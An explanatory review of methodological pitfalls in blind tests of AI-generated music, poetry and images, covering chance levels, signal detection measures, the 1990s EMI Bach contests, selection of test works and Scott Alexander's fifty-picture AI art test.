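# Methodological pitfalls in blind tests of machine-generated music, poetry and images

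## What a blind test of art measures

A blind test of machine-made art asks people, called raters, to judge poems, pictures or pieces of music without telling them whether a human or a machine made each one. Each work or excerpt they judge is called an item. Some tests ask raters to guess the maker, and others ask what they like. As early as 1990, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a 28-question test in which sixteen judges tried to tell human verse from the output of his program, the Cybernetic Poet. They got 48 per cent right, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Aesthetics and Evaluations*, lecture notes from a 2010 course on computer music. Researchers have since run similar tests on songs, paintings, portraits and the prose of language models. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), a listening study of AI-made songs, notes that people in the field commonly count listeners' confusion as a success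 for the model.

### Telling apart, preferring, judging better

Researchers use blind tests to study whether raters can tell machine-made work from human work, which they prefer, and which is better. A discrimination test, in which raters say which works are machine-made, addresses the first question. A preference test, in which raters choose the work they like more or rate its quality, addresses the second. Neither test settles which works are better unless someone first says what "better" means and why these raters are fit to judge it.

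*Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (Lerch, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) argues that the discrimination test conflates being indistinguishable from human work with artistic success. Its example is a model trained on students' compositions. If listeners cannot tell the model's pieces from the students' own, the model writes like a student, but both sets of pieces may be clumsy. A listener might also spot the machine's piece every time because no human would play anything so strange, and like it more for that. *Generative Music Evaluation* (Loughran and O'Neill, 2016) objects to human imitation as a target for a similar reason, since a system that has to pass for human gets no credit for producing anything else.

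The gap between preference and quality is harder to define. Lerch and colleagues observe that studies of aesthetic quality mostly ask how much listeners like a piece or how interesting they find it. But liking is a response in the listener, while coherence within a style is a property of the music. The same distinction matters for poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, report that non-expert readers rated poems by ChatGPT higher than poems by well-known poets. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). Both papers can be right, since people who seldom read poetry may well enjoy a banal poem. Someone who thinks a poem's quality is the pleasure it gives will deny that preference and quality differ, but still has to say which readers' pleasure counts.

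Whether a person likes a work and whether they think a human made it are separate questions, but the answers can influence each other. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures and could then name a favourite. After controlling for differences between respondents and between pictures, respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their own favourite. The link was positive for all 50 pictures and about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human ones. The direction of influence is unclear from the data. People may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it, take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it, or just try to keep their answers consistent. In each case, their scores for telling human work from AI work partly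 reflect their taste.

### Formats and chance levels

Ens and Pasquier (2020), in *Improved Listening Experiment Design for Generative Systems*, sort listening tests into four formats, which work equally well for poems and pictures. In the first, raters get a single item and say whether a human or a machine made it. In the second, they get a pair, one work of each kind, and pick the human one. In the third, they get the same kind of pair but pick the better work. In the fourth, they score items on a scale, and the researcher compares the average for each source. Kader and Karmaker (2025), in *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*, class both the second and third formats as comparison-based tests, so anyone reading such a result has to check which question the raters answered.

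Each format has its own chance level, the score that guessing would produce. On single items with two possible answers, a rater who tosses a coin can expect 50 per cent, while a rater who always gives the same answer scores that answer's share of the items. Of the 50 pictures that Chen and colleagues studied, 26 were AI-made, so a rater who always answered "AI" would have scored 52 per cent. If 80 of 100 items were machine-made, the same strategy would score 80 per cent. Fifty per cent is therefore a safe baseline for single items only when the two kinds are equally common.

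Forced choice from a pair avoids this problem. If the order is random, a rater who always picks the left-hand work will still score 50 per cent on average. Pairs are also easier to judge, because the rater can compare the two works. Under the standard model of such judgements, which also underlies the sensitivity formula below, an unbiased rater who scores 69 per cent on single items would score 76 per cent on pairs of the same material. Percentages from the two formats are therefore not directly comparable.

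When raters choose the better work, no answer is right or wrong, and 50 per cent means the votes split evenly. The raters may have no preference, or they may form two groups with strong and opposite tastes. A rating scale has no chance level. The researcher compares two average ratings, and a difference of zero is the natural reference point.

Extra answer options also change the score expected from guessing. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people working online with human and AI teammates, offered the answers "AI", "Human" and "Not sure". It reported the "Not sure" answers separately and excluded them from its measure of sensitivity. A person who picked among the three at random would score 33 per cent on average if "Not sure" counted as a mistake, and 50 per cent if it was excluded. A score of 40 per cent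 would be above chance under the first rule and below chance under the second, so readers need to know which rule was used.

### How this differs from Turing's test

These experiments differ from the game Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), though writers often call them Turing tests. In Turing's game, an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the measure is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. The benchmark is therefore the error rate in the game between humans, not 50 per cent. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

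Questioning matters most in tests of art. Turing imagined an examiner asking the author of a sonnet why "a summer's day" should not be "a spring day". The author replies that the line would not scan, then answers a follow-up question about a winter's day. A rater in a blind test of poetry sees only a finished poem that someone else picked, and cannot question the author. The MIT lecture notes therefore file blind comparisons of music under "Musical Output Toy Test", where "toy" means a test of a fragment of human ability. According to the notes, every musical test up to then had been reported as a win for the computer, which raises doubt about how hard the tests were to pass.

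Even so, the conclusions tend to be as broad as Turing's. *Towards Evaluation of Autonomously Generated Musical Compositions* (Kvak, 2022) describes a seemingly obvious way to measure computational creativity, which is to call a composing system creative if listeners cannot tell its pieces from those of real composers. Lerch and colleagues' student-imitating model would count as creative by this standard. They would use the discrimination test only to check that a system meets the baseline standard of a particular style.

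### Sensitivity and response bias

The percentage of correct answers depends on both sensitivity, which is how well raters separate the two kinds of work, and response bias, which is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the item. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates the two. In this theory, every item gives the rater a weaker or stronger impression of being machine-made, and the rater answers "machine" when the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions from machine works and human works, and bias depends on where the threshold lies.

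Two rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate is the share of machine-made items that raters call machine-made. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-made items that they call machine-made. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

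The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that raters do not distinguish machine-made work from human work. The criterion, c, is zero for a rater who favours neither answer, negative for one who leans towards "machine" and positive for one who leans towards "human".

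Suppose that two groups each judge 100 poems, 50 by machines and 50 by people. Group A is suspicious and calls 40 of the machine poems and 25 of the human poems machine-made. Group B is more trusting and calls 25 of the machine poems and 10 of the human poems machine-made. Both groups judge 65 poems correctly. Group A is right about 40 machine poems and 25 human poems, and Group B is right about 25 machine poems and 40 human poems.

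| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (suspicious) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Group B (trusting) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 65% | 0.84 | +0.42 |

Suppose two groups are equally good at telling machine poems from human ones, but Group A is more inclined to call a poem machine-made. If a researcher tests them on machine poems alone, Group A might score 80 per cent and Group B 50 per cent. Group A would then seem better at the task, and the researcher would wrongly report that Group B was guessing.

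Equal accuracy can also hide unequal sensitivity. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave AI models the task they had earlier given 1,667 adults, sorting real photographs of faces from AI-made versions. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 88.6 per cent, and people in their twenties 88.5 per cent. The model had caught all 132 AI images while also calling 22.7 per cent of the real photographs AI. Its d′ was 3.41 against roughly 2.4 for the young adults, and its c was −0.97 where theirs was near zero. It saw more than they did and lost the advantage through suspicion. (A hit rate of exactly 1 would make z infinite. The usual repair is to add half a hit to the count and one to the number of trials.)

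### Scores below 50 per cent

If raters score reliably below 50 per cent on a balanced set of items, at 45 per cent for example, they are responding to a real difference between human and machine work but reading it the wrong way round, and their d′ is negative. Raters who perceive no difference call both kinds of work "machine" equally often, apart from luck. Their hit rate then equals their false-alarm rate, and their accuracy is 50 per cent however strong their bias. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of language models as judges of authorship, explains that a bias towards "human" moves the threshold equally for all texts, so it cannot make human texts look more machine-like than the machine's.

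Porter and Machery's readers showed a weak but real ability to sort AI poems from human ones, but they swapped the labels. They were right in 46.6 per cent of 16,340 judgements, and they called the AI poems human more often than they did the human poems. If every answer were reversed, the score would be 53.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues, who reanalysed a second experiment by Porter and Machery, offer a plausible explanation for the swap. Each extra point that a reader gave a poem on a seven-point scale went with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of the answer "human". Readers rated the AI poems higher, so they may have mislabelled them because they took merit as a sign of a human author.

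*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) showed judges two short answers to a question about a story, one by a person and one by a language model. GPT-4, judging its own answers against people's, scored a d′ of 0.79 when asked to pick the AI's answer and −1.11 when asked to pick the human's. It tended to pick the longer answer under both instructions. Its own answers were usually longer, so this tendency helped it find the AI's answer but pushed it below chance when it had to find the human's.

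None of this applies to a low score from only a few answers. Kvak gave three listeners five two-way questions each, and they got 60, 0 and 20 per cent right, or 4 out of 15 overall. Guessing would do as badly or worse about one time in seventeen.

### From one score to "people cannot tell"

Reports of blind tests typically conclude that people cannot tell machine-made art from human art, based on one group of raters who scored close to chance on one set of items and one task. A problem with the items, the raters, the framing or the scoring can undermine this conclusion, even if the other three are sound.

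Nobody can test everything a system might produce, so the test items serve as a sample. Ens and Pasquier treat the excerpts as a random sample, like the participants. This matters because some works are much easier than others to identify as human or machine-made. If someone picks the items by hand, the result applies only to that selection. The result is also specific to how the researcher pairs the items. *Echoes of Humanity*, for example, reports that listeners did no better than guessing when human and AI songs were paired at random.

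The result of a blind test also depends on who is judging. In Kim and colleagues' study, accuracy on portraits from a single pool ranged from 88.5 per cent among adults in their twenties to 65.9 per cent among those in their sixties. Lerch and colleagues doubt that lay listeners know what distinguishes a Bach chorale from other classical music. If they don't, their failure to spot a fake chorale reveals little about the fake. Even when every human rater fails, there may still be detectable differences. In a later round of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which used answers by GPT-5, human judges distinguished the sources only weakly, but a simple statistical model identified them with 92.5 per cent accuracy from features such as typing errors and punctuation.

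The framing of the task also affects scores. In that round, people shown the same kind of pairs had a d′ of 0.77 when asked to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. A researcher who had used only the second wording would have come much closer to concluding that people cannot tell the difference. Framing can affect ratings too. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), songs had an average rating of 3.18 when listeners believed they were soundtracks and 2.87 when they came with no label.

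Scoring is the part of a blind test that readers check least. It includes the chance level, the treatment of "Not sure" answers, the choice between raw accuracy and d′, and the handling of differences too small to detect. Lerch and colleagues note that researchers who run discrimination tests on music usually hope to find no difference, yet analyse the answers with tools such as the t-test, which can provide evidence of a difference but not of its absence. A small or noisy sample then makes the hoped-for result more likely. Showing that two kinds of work are practically the same to raters requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin the researcher fixed in advance.

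## The Bach contests of the 1990s: how many works, and which excerpts

In 1997 the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of J. S. Bach at the University of Oregon, and the audience voted on who had written each one. One was by Bach and one by Steve Larson, a music theorist. The third was by Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), a program that the composer David Cope had been developing since the early 1980s. According to Garcia's *Algorithmic Music* (2015), the audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's, and so attributed Bach's piece to Larson. Larson found it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people. Journalists still cite the contest as early evidence that listeners cannot tell computer music from human music.

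### What the audiences voted

In another version of the vote that circulates online, the audience recognised the Bach but attributed EMI's piece to Larson and Larson's to EMI. People mistook Larson's piece for the machine's in both versions, but they took EMI's for real Bach in the first and for a living person's imitation of Bach in the second. Someone who matches three composers to three pieces at random will get one right on average, so the second version is an ordinary chance result and the first is worse than chance. Neither version includes vote counts, so the margins could have been narrow or wide.

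Retellings also vary in smaller details, and some have three pianists instead of one. Garcia says that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised the contest and places him at the University of Oregon. He worked at Indiana University, though his doctorate was from Oregon, according to UC Santa Cruz (1996). Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* omits Larson, and so omits the finding that listeners took a skilled human for a computer. Hofstadter did organise a different vote that autumn. Stanford Channel's *Musical Composition Part 4* covers a symposium at Stanford with a two-hour concert of unlabelled pieces by EMI and by famous composers. The Oregon contest is better remembered, although a two-hour concert could include many more works than the three played at Oregon.

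Hofstadter also held votes at his lectures on EMI around the United States and Canada. According to *Sounds Like Bach*, he nearly always presented a handful of small two-voice pieces, told the audience that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asked them to vote. Usually about two thirds picked the genuine Bach, and those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. Audiences did better than the Oregon story would suggest. But with two pieces to choose from, the same score would result if one third recognised the Bach and everyone else guessed, so it does not show that two thirds could hear the difference.

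Hofstadter usually followed this with two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook the EMI piece for the Chopin, and a student who had made the same mistake wrote to him of "a collective gasp". Hofstadter concludes that people with decades of training can sometimes mistake an EMI piece for a genuine work by the composer it imitates. One audience vote is enough to support that conclusion, but the Eastman lecture was the most striking of many, so it is a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen.

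Hofstadter's larger worries need more evidence. In his gloomier moods he feared that Chopin, music as a whole, or the human mind was "a lot shallower" than he had thought. That would follow only if EMI produced such pieces dependably and the resemblance went deeper than a composer's trademarks. Hofstadter asks how much of a listener's "this sounds like X" is a response to shallow features of style. His reaction to the first EMI mazurka he played was more qualified than the Eastman vote. In a passage quoted by Blagojević in *I'll be Bach* (2025), he writes that he could easily have believed a Chopin-loving graduate student had written it, but was unsure whether he would have accepted it as Chopin's.

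### Why a large audience cannot make up for three pieces

A formula shows how much the sample of works matters. Suppose that R raters each judge the same K works, and that both the raters and the works are random samples. The variance of their mean accuracy is then

Var(mean accuracy) = σ²(works)/K + σ²(raters)/R + σ²(residual)/(RK)

The first term comes from differences in difficulty between works, and the second from differences in skill between raters. The third covers everything else, such as lucky guesses or one rater's familiarity with one piece. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the test's result and the true average. A bigger audience shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

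Suppose accuracy varies between works with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the average is 50 per cent, about two thirds of works would score between 35 and 65 per cent. With three works, this variation alone gives a standard error of 15/√3, or about 8.7 points, however large the audience. Allowing two standard errors either way, an observed score of 50 per cent would fit a true average anywhere from about 33 to 67 per cent. With fifty works, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points and the range narrows to 46–54 per cent.

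The table adds the other two terms. It assumes that raters' skill has a standard deviation of 0.10 and that overall accuracy is near 50 per cent, which leaves a residual variance of 0.2175.

| Works | Raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.087 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 0.021 |

Thirty people who hear fifty pieces give a far more precise estimate than 3,000 people who hear three. The Oregon test was weaker still, because only one of its three pieces was EMI's. Its estimate of how often EMI's pieces pass for Bach rests on one work (K = 1) and, assuming the same spread between works, has a standard error of at least 0.15. The same applies to the Eastman test, which used a single EMI mazurka.

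Researchers have nonetheless paid more attention to the number of listeners than to the number of works. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) gives four requirements for a listening test, none of which concerns the number of works: enough listeners of sufficient diversity, a spread of musical knowledge, a controlled environment, and the same instructions and stimuli for everyone. The survey describes a public test of BachBot, a later Bach-imitating system, as the largest human evaluation up to then because 2,336 people took part. The fourth requirement can do harm, because listeners have limited patience and a shared playlist must therefore be short. If each listener hears a different selection from a large pool, the test covers more works without anyone having to hear more music.

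### Who chose the pieces

The formula accounts for an unlucky random draw of works, but not for someone choosing them. Garcia does not record who picked the Oregon pieces or from how many candidates. The supply was certainly large. According to Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*, Cope once left the program running while he went out for a sandwich and came back to 5,000 Bach-style chorales. If somebody enters the best of a large batch, a practice called best-of-n selection, the audience is judging that person's choice as well as the program.

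The human works in the test also have to be chosen. Cope devised a listening test called the Game and published a version of it in his book *Virtual Music* (2001). According to Blagojević, he used pieces that the public did not know and that he considered average, because mixing poor human works with outstanding machine works could mislead listeners. Anyone who recognised a piece was supposed to drop out. These precautions are sensible, but they leave Cope, who wrote EMI, to decide which Bach and EMI pieces are average. Leaving out the famous pieces may also remove some of the best human ones, so the Game can at most compare EMI with lesser-known Bach.

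The Game's scoring rule also has problems. Cope took a score of about six out of twelve as a sign that human and machine music are hard to tell apart, and more than eight or fewer than four as a sign that the program had failed to imitate convincingly. But someone choosing between two answers by coin toss would score outside the range of four to eight about one time in seven. A player who could identify 65 per cent of pieces would still score within that range nearly two times in three. Also, six is the average score from guessing only if each question has two possible answers. In the rounds on Bach chorales and Chopin mazurkas, players had to separate the composer, human imitators and EMI, so someone guessing would be right about a third of the time.

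### Short pieces in a strict style

EMI's method suited the material in these contests. Hofstadter reduces it to two steps, chopping up existing pieces and reassembling the fragments. Each voice has to flow from one fragment to the next much as it does in the source pieces, and each fragment has to sit at a similar point in the new piece as it did in its source. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which a piece must fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture.

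Cope, in *Recombinant Music*, traces the idea to the musical dice games of Haydn and Mozart, in which players could rearrange fragments in many ways and still get viable music. Smoliar (1994), in *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?*, points out that most of Mozart's work on his game went into making the alternatives for each bar interchangeable, so that any throw of the dice produced a passable dance. He concludes that Mozart composed whatever the dice produced and, by the same reasoning, that Cope composed EMI's music.

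Bach's chorales come close to this situation. Cope entered about 300 of them into EMI's database, so the program had many similar fragments to choose from. Strict rules about how the voices move make it easier to check whether two fragments will join smoothly. Every fragment starts out as real Bach, so listeners can detect the program's work only from the joins and the order. An excerpt shorter than one fragment would simply be Bach. The program's task would be harder with a style that had looser rules, or a composer who changed manner from work to work.

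In a passage that Smoliar quotes, Cope writes that the new works inherit the style of the period and, "to a lesser degree", that of the individual composer. Listeners who know only roughly what Baroque music sounds like would be listening for the period style, which EMI did best. Smoliar thinks EMI's music is convincing only on the surface, and he expects serious Mozart scholars to recognize its Mozart as imitation after listening for a bit, but a short excerpt may end before they can.

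The qualities that take time to hear are mostly those of long-range form. A listener has to wait to find out whether a theme develops, whether it returns at a meaningful point, and whether the ending resolves what came before. Repetition is also hard to judge from a clip, because thirty seconds cannot reveal that a program never returns to an idea, or that it returns to the same one every thirty seconds. University of Toronto Magazine describes another computer imitation of Bach that has no overarching structure or sense of a developing idea, and notes that a classical music enthusiast would detect this with time. Music from early versions of EMI similarly tended to wander.

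*Coupled Recurrent Models for Polyphonic Music Composition* (2018) reports an experiment that varied clip length directly. Twenty people judged five sets of ten clips, which ranged in length from 10 to 50 frames, the model's units of musical time. Listeners with a musical education averaged 4.9 out of 10 correct on the shortest clips, then 6.0, 6.4, 6.9 and, on the longest, 7.0. A researcher who had used only the shortest clips would have reported that trained listeners were guessing. The subgroup was small, and the sets may have differed in difficulty as well as length. But the proportion correct rose by 0.21 from the shortest clips to the longest, while under the spread between works assumed above, the chance selection of clips would typically produce a difference of about 0.07 between two sets of ten.

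### The pianist and the show of hands

EMI produced notes, which then had to be performed. Cope could not find a pianist for EMI's first album, so he used a Disklavier, a piano that plays itself. Garcia quotes him complaining that the first three reviews were negative because the music sounded stiff, and that the critics had judged the performance instead of the composition. Kerner played all three pieces for the Oregon audience, so listeners at least could not rely on a mechanical sound to identify EMI's work.

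A human performer can also skew the result, since good phrasing can give a passage direction that the score lacks. Smoliar argues that audiences listen to performances rather than compositions, and that EMI's music gained a good deal from skilled musicians who played it as seriously as they would play Bach. A performer can also reveal which piece is which. A pianist may play a piece she has known for years differently from one she learned last week, and if she knows which is the Bach, her playing may show it. If three pianists had shared the programme, as some retellings have it, the audience could have been comparing the pianists rather than the pieces.

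*Coupled Recurrent Models* removed the performer by synthesising every clip from the score. This treated both sources equally, but it made all the clips sound less like real music, and the authors acknowledge that the task became less informative. Neither solution is neutral, so researchers should state whether their test evaluates scores or finished performances.

The voting is another weak point. People at events like these usually raise their hands in view of one another, and someone who is unsure may follow a neighbour or the professor in the front row. The formula assumes that the R raters judge independently. If copying produces a correlation of ρ between any two votes, R votes are equivalent to only about R/(1 + (R − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 votes are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most ten. If the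 whole room follows one confident guesser, the vote counts as one guess, and someone matching three composers to three pieces at random would produce Garcia's version of the Oregon result one time in six.

*Towards a Deep Improviser* (2017) describes a similar group vote twenty years later, which its authors call informal. Twenty-one researchers listened together to three keyboard pieces of 75 to 100 seconds each: an extract from Morton Feldman's *Piano Four Hands*, a piece by a deep learning system called Deep Improviser, and a piece by an older algorithm. They first voted for their favourite, and 15 chose the older algorithm's piece. They then voted on which piece was by the deep learning system. Eleven chose the Feldman, ten correctly chose the Deep Improviser piece, and nobody chose the older algorithm's.

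The authors concluded that listeners did not readily identify their system. Independent guessers would average seven correct votes and reach ten or more about one time in eight, so ten is weak evidence either way. The zero is more interesting, because 21 independent guessers would leave that piece without a vote only about once in 5,000 tries. The researchers clearly agreed on something, but we cannot tell from the vote whether they heard it in the music, followed other people's raised hands, or thought the piece they had just applauded as their favourite was an unlikely candidate. Written ballots would have ruled out the second explanation.

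### Later comparisons

He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, summarise a later blind comparison that used ratings instead of a single vote. Fifty musically knowledgeable listeners heard classical string quartets and piano improvisations by people and by algorithms, and rated them on aesthetic pleasure, stylistic success, repetition, melody, harmony and rhythm. The human excerpts generally did better, and the deep learning systems did not consistently beat older algorithmic methods. Separate ratings are more useful here than a guess about the maker because they can show where a piece falls short. He and Sun caution that differences in the systems and in production quality may explain part of the gap.

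That finding applies only to the systems and classical styles tested. EMI and its early successors produced scores for others to perform, whereas systems such as Suno turn a written prompt into a finished recording, so listeners now judge the composing, playing and production together. Studies in He and Sun's review reflect this change. In one, 101 people had difficulty telling AI-made Japanese pop from human-made songs, though they rated the human songs as more emotionally intense. Another used 16 human pieces and 16 by Suno, a much better sample of works than Oregon's. In a third, with 32 progressive metal fans, some AI excerpts came close to human music on particular qualities, but the excerpts had been selected.

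## Selecting the works: GPT-2 poems and a fifty-picture test

Researchers usually choose the works for a blind test in only one way, so readers cannot see how much the choice affected the results. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) compared two ways in the same experiment. They had GPT-2 write batches of poems, then gave some raters a random poem from each batch and others the poem the researchers thought best. Raters who got the random poems could often tell them from human poems, while those who got the selected poems did little better than guessing. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so these scores don't show how well current models write poetry.

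### Random poems and picked poems

Köbis and Mossink ran two studies with a total of 830 participants. In the first, 30 people with no training in poetry continued a poem from its two opening lines and could win €2 if a judge preferred their version to GPT-2's. The researchers drew 20 of these poems at random. GPT-2 continued the same two lines, and the researchers chose ten of its poems that had a recognisable feature of verse, such as rhyme or alliteration. Raters saw ten pairs, each with one amateur poem and one by GPT-2, and correctly identified which was which 50.2 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured GPT-2, because the researchers selected its poems more strictly than the amateurs'.

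The second study used poems by professional poets, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. A larger version of GPT-2 wrote several continuations of each poem's first two lines. In one condition the two researchers agreed on the best continuation, and in the other they drew one at random from the same outputs. The human poems were the same in both conditions, so any difference in scores came from the selection.

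| | Random GPT-2 poems | Picked GPT-2 poems |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in the discrimination test | 89 | 96 |
| Correct answers | 65.5% | 53.7% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Votes for the human poem in the preference test | 66.9% | 62.3% |

Picking the poems lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, a gap that luck among the raters would produce less than once in a thousand times. The evidence that raters could not detect the picked poems at all is much weaker. Their average is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 50 to 58 per cent, and the authors' own Bayesian analysis found only "anecdotal" support for the idea that they were guessing. The paper's subtitle nevertheless announces evidence that "people cannot differentiate AI-generated from human-written poetry". Across both conditions raters got 59.4 per cent right, clearly above chance, so the subtitle fits only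 the picked poems. The abstract does state this condition. (One sentence in the results swaps the two conditions, but the figures and the discussion agree with the abstract.)

Köbis and Mossink paid raters for accuracy because a low score may otherwise reflect lack of effort rather than inability to tell the poems apart. Raters earned €0.50 for a correct answer on one pair drawn at random from the ten, so each correct answer was worth five cents on average. The incentive was small, and no unpaid group took part for comparison. But raters of the random poems had the same incentive and did well, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for the low score on the picked ones. Raters who could name the poets did better, so some of them may have recognised a famous poem without noticing anything about GPT-2's.

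A separate group of 384 people said which poem in each pair they liked more. Half of them knew which poem was GPT-2's, but this made no measurable difference to their votes. Selecting the GPT-2 poems raised their share of the votes here too, but by less than five percentage points. People still preferred the human poem more than six times out of ten, even though the selected GPT-2 poems could come close to passing as human.

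### What picking the best of a batch adds

A simple model shows how much someone can gain by generating n works and keeping the best. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected quality of the best work, measured in standard deviations above the average, is then

E(best of n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, Φ(x) is the share of works below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. This is the case for the largest value of a more general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022).

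| Works generated | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Most of the gain from picking the best work comes from the first few attempts. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten works will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred only one more. For the 5,000 chorales that Cope's program wrote, the figure would be about 3.7. Whatever the distribution, the best of ten will beat a fresh output from the same model ten times out of eleven.

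Suppose that human poems are on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a model's. If a researcher compares the best of ten machine poems with randomly chosen human poems, the gap disappears, although the model has not improved. Taking the best of ten human poems as well restores the gap, provided that human poems vary as much as the model's. If one source varies more, taking the best from both favours that source.

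These figures assume that the person choosing judges quality perfectly. If that person's judgement correlates at ρ with whatever the raters respond to, the expected gain is ρ times the figure in the table. At a correlation of 0.5, the piece chosen from ten is expected to be only about 0.77 standard deviations above average. Readers cannot estimate the gain from a report that gives neither the size of the batch nor the skill of the person choosing.

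### The model and the person using it

Whether selection is a flaw depends on the claim. Testing whether GPT-2 writes poems that pass as human requires its typical poems, but selection is legitimate if the claim is that a person with GPT-2 can produce such a poem, because that person would naturally run the program several times and discard the failures. Köbis and Mossink similarly distinguish between a writing aid, whose user chooses among outputs, and a chatbot that publishes whatever it generates. They mention an interview with GPT-2 in The Economist, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised because it contained only the most coherent and funny replies. Readers expect an interview to show how the interviewee usually answers, so the selection misled them, as it would not have in an anthology.

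An open rule avoids the confusion. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets out the terms of a bet about image generators. A model would make ten images for each of five prompts, one of which asked for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one image that was correct in every detail. If each image for a prompt has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of the ten is correct is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. When p is only 7 per cent, that chance is slightly more than half. The rule therefore required little of a typical image, but both sides had agreed to it and anyone could see what a win would mean.

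Human selection is easier to overlook when it happens before the researcher collects the works. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 master's students with a background in cognitive or computer science to identify pictures by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. A good picture depends on the prompt and often takes several attempts, so she used pictures that OpenAI had posted on social media, which she expected to be free of errors. She then looked for human paintings of similar style and content. She writes that this method lets DALL-E 2 count as the machine in a Turing test. But OpenAI had an incentive to post its best pictures, and readers cannot tell how many it rejected. The results therefore reflect the choices of OpenAI's publicity staff as well as the model's ability.

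### How Alexander chose fifty pictures

In October 2024 Alexander posted on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the fifty-picture test that Chen and colleagues later reanalysed. About 11,000 readers took it, and their median score was 60 per cent. In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* he reports the results and is unusually frank about how he picked the pictures, so one can work out whether each choice raised or lowered the score.

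Most of the AI pictures came from volunteers among his readers, and a few came from websites for AI art. Alexander rejected the many submissions that had garbled text, misshapen hands or similar deformities. Suppose, for example, that four in ten AI pictures have a flaw that everyone notices, and that people identify 60 per cent of the rest. They would identify 76 per cent of a random sample of AI pictures but only 60 per cent of the cleaned-up set. Alexander doesn't say how many pictures he rejected, so readers can't use his result to work out how often people would identify AI pictures in a random sample.

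He also avoided what he calls the DALL-E "house style", because he says everyone already knows it is AI, and similar styles whose colour and lighting few human artists could match. This removed the pictures that respondents would have found easiest to identify by style alone.

For the human pictures, he chose well-regarded works but left out those with features that would prove a human had made them. He avoided legible text, because generators of the time tended to garble it, and complicated poses like those of wrestlers, because the generators lost track of the limbs. He also left out pop art, because they handled its clean lines and repeated images poorly. He had to be sure, too, that humans had made the pictures. Astral Codex Ten explains that each was by a famous artist, dated from before 2018, or came from an online artist who had shown preliminary sketches or similar evidence.

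All these exclusions made the test harder. Alexander says they make it unrepresentative of a world in which many AI pictures have errors and some human pictures show obvious signs of a human hand. He had planned to use 40 pictures but raised the number to 50 because he received so many exceptionally good AI submissions.

The newsletter Read Max points out that two people, Jack Galler and Ryan Wise, prompted 17 of the AI pictures. Chen and colleagues give figures for each picture, so Galler and Wise's pictures can be compared with everyone else's.

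| Maker | Pictures | Average share of respondents who judged them human |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Galler, with AI | 8 | 66% |
| Ryan Wise, with AI | 9 | 41% |
| Other or unknown makers, with AI | 9 | 20% |
| Human artists | 24 | 63% |

Respondents judged Galler's pictures to be human slightly more often than the human-made ones, but they recognised most of the other AI pictures. The overall average for AI pictures, 42 per cent, describes neither group. Eight more pictures by Galler could have brought the score close to chance, while leaving his out would have made AI pictures seem fairly easy to spot. His skill may not explain the difference, because his pictures mostly imitate traditional painting, whereas many of those in the third row are digital fantasy art, and respondents had strong ideas about which of these styles a machine would use.

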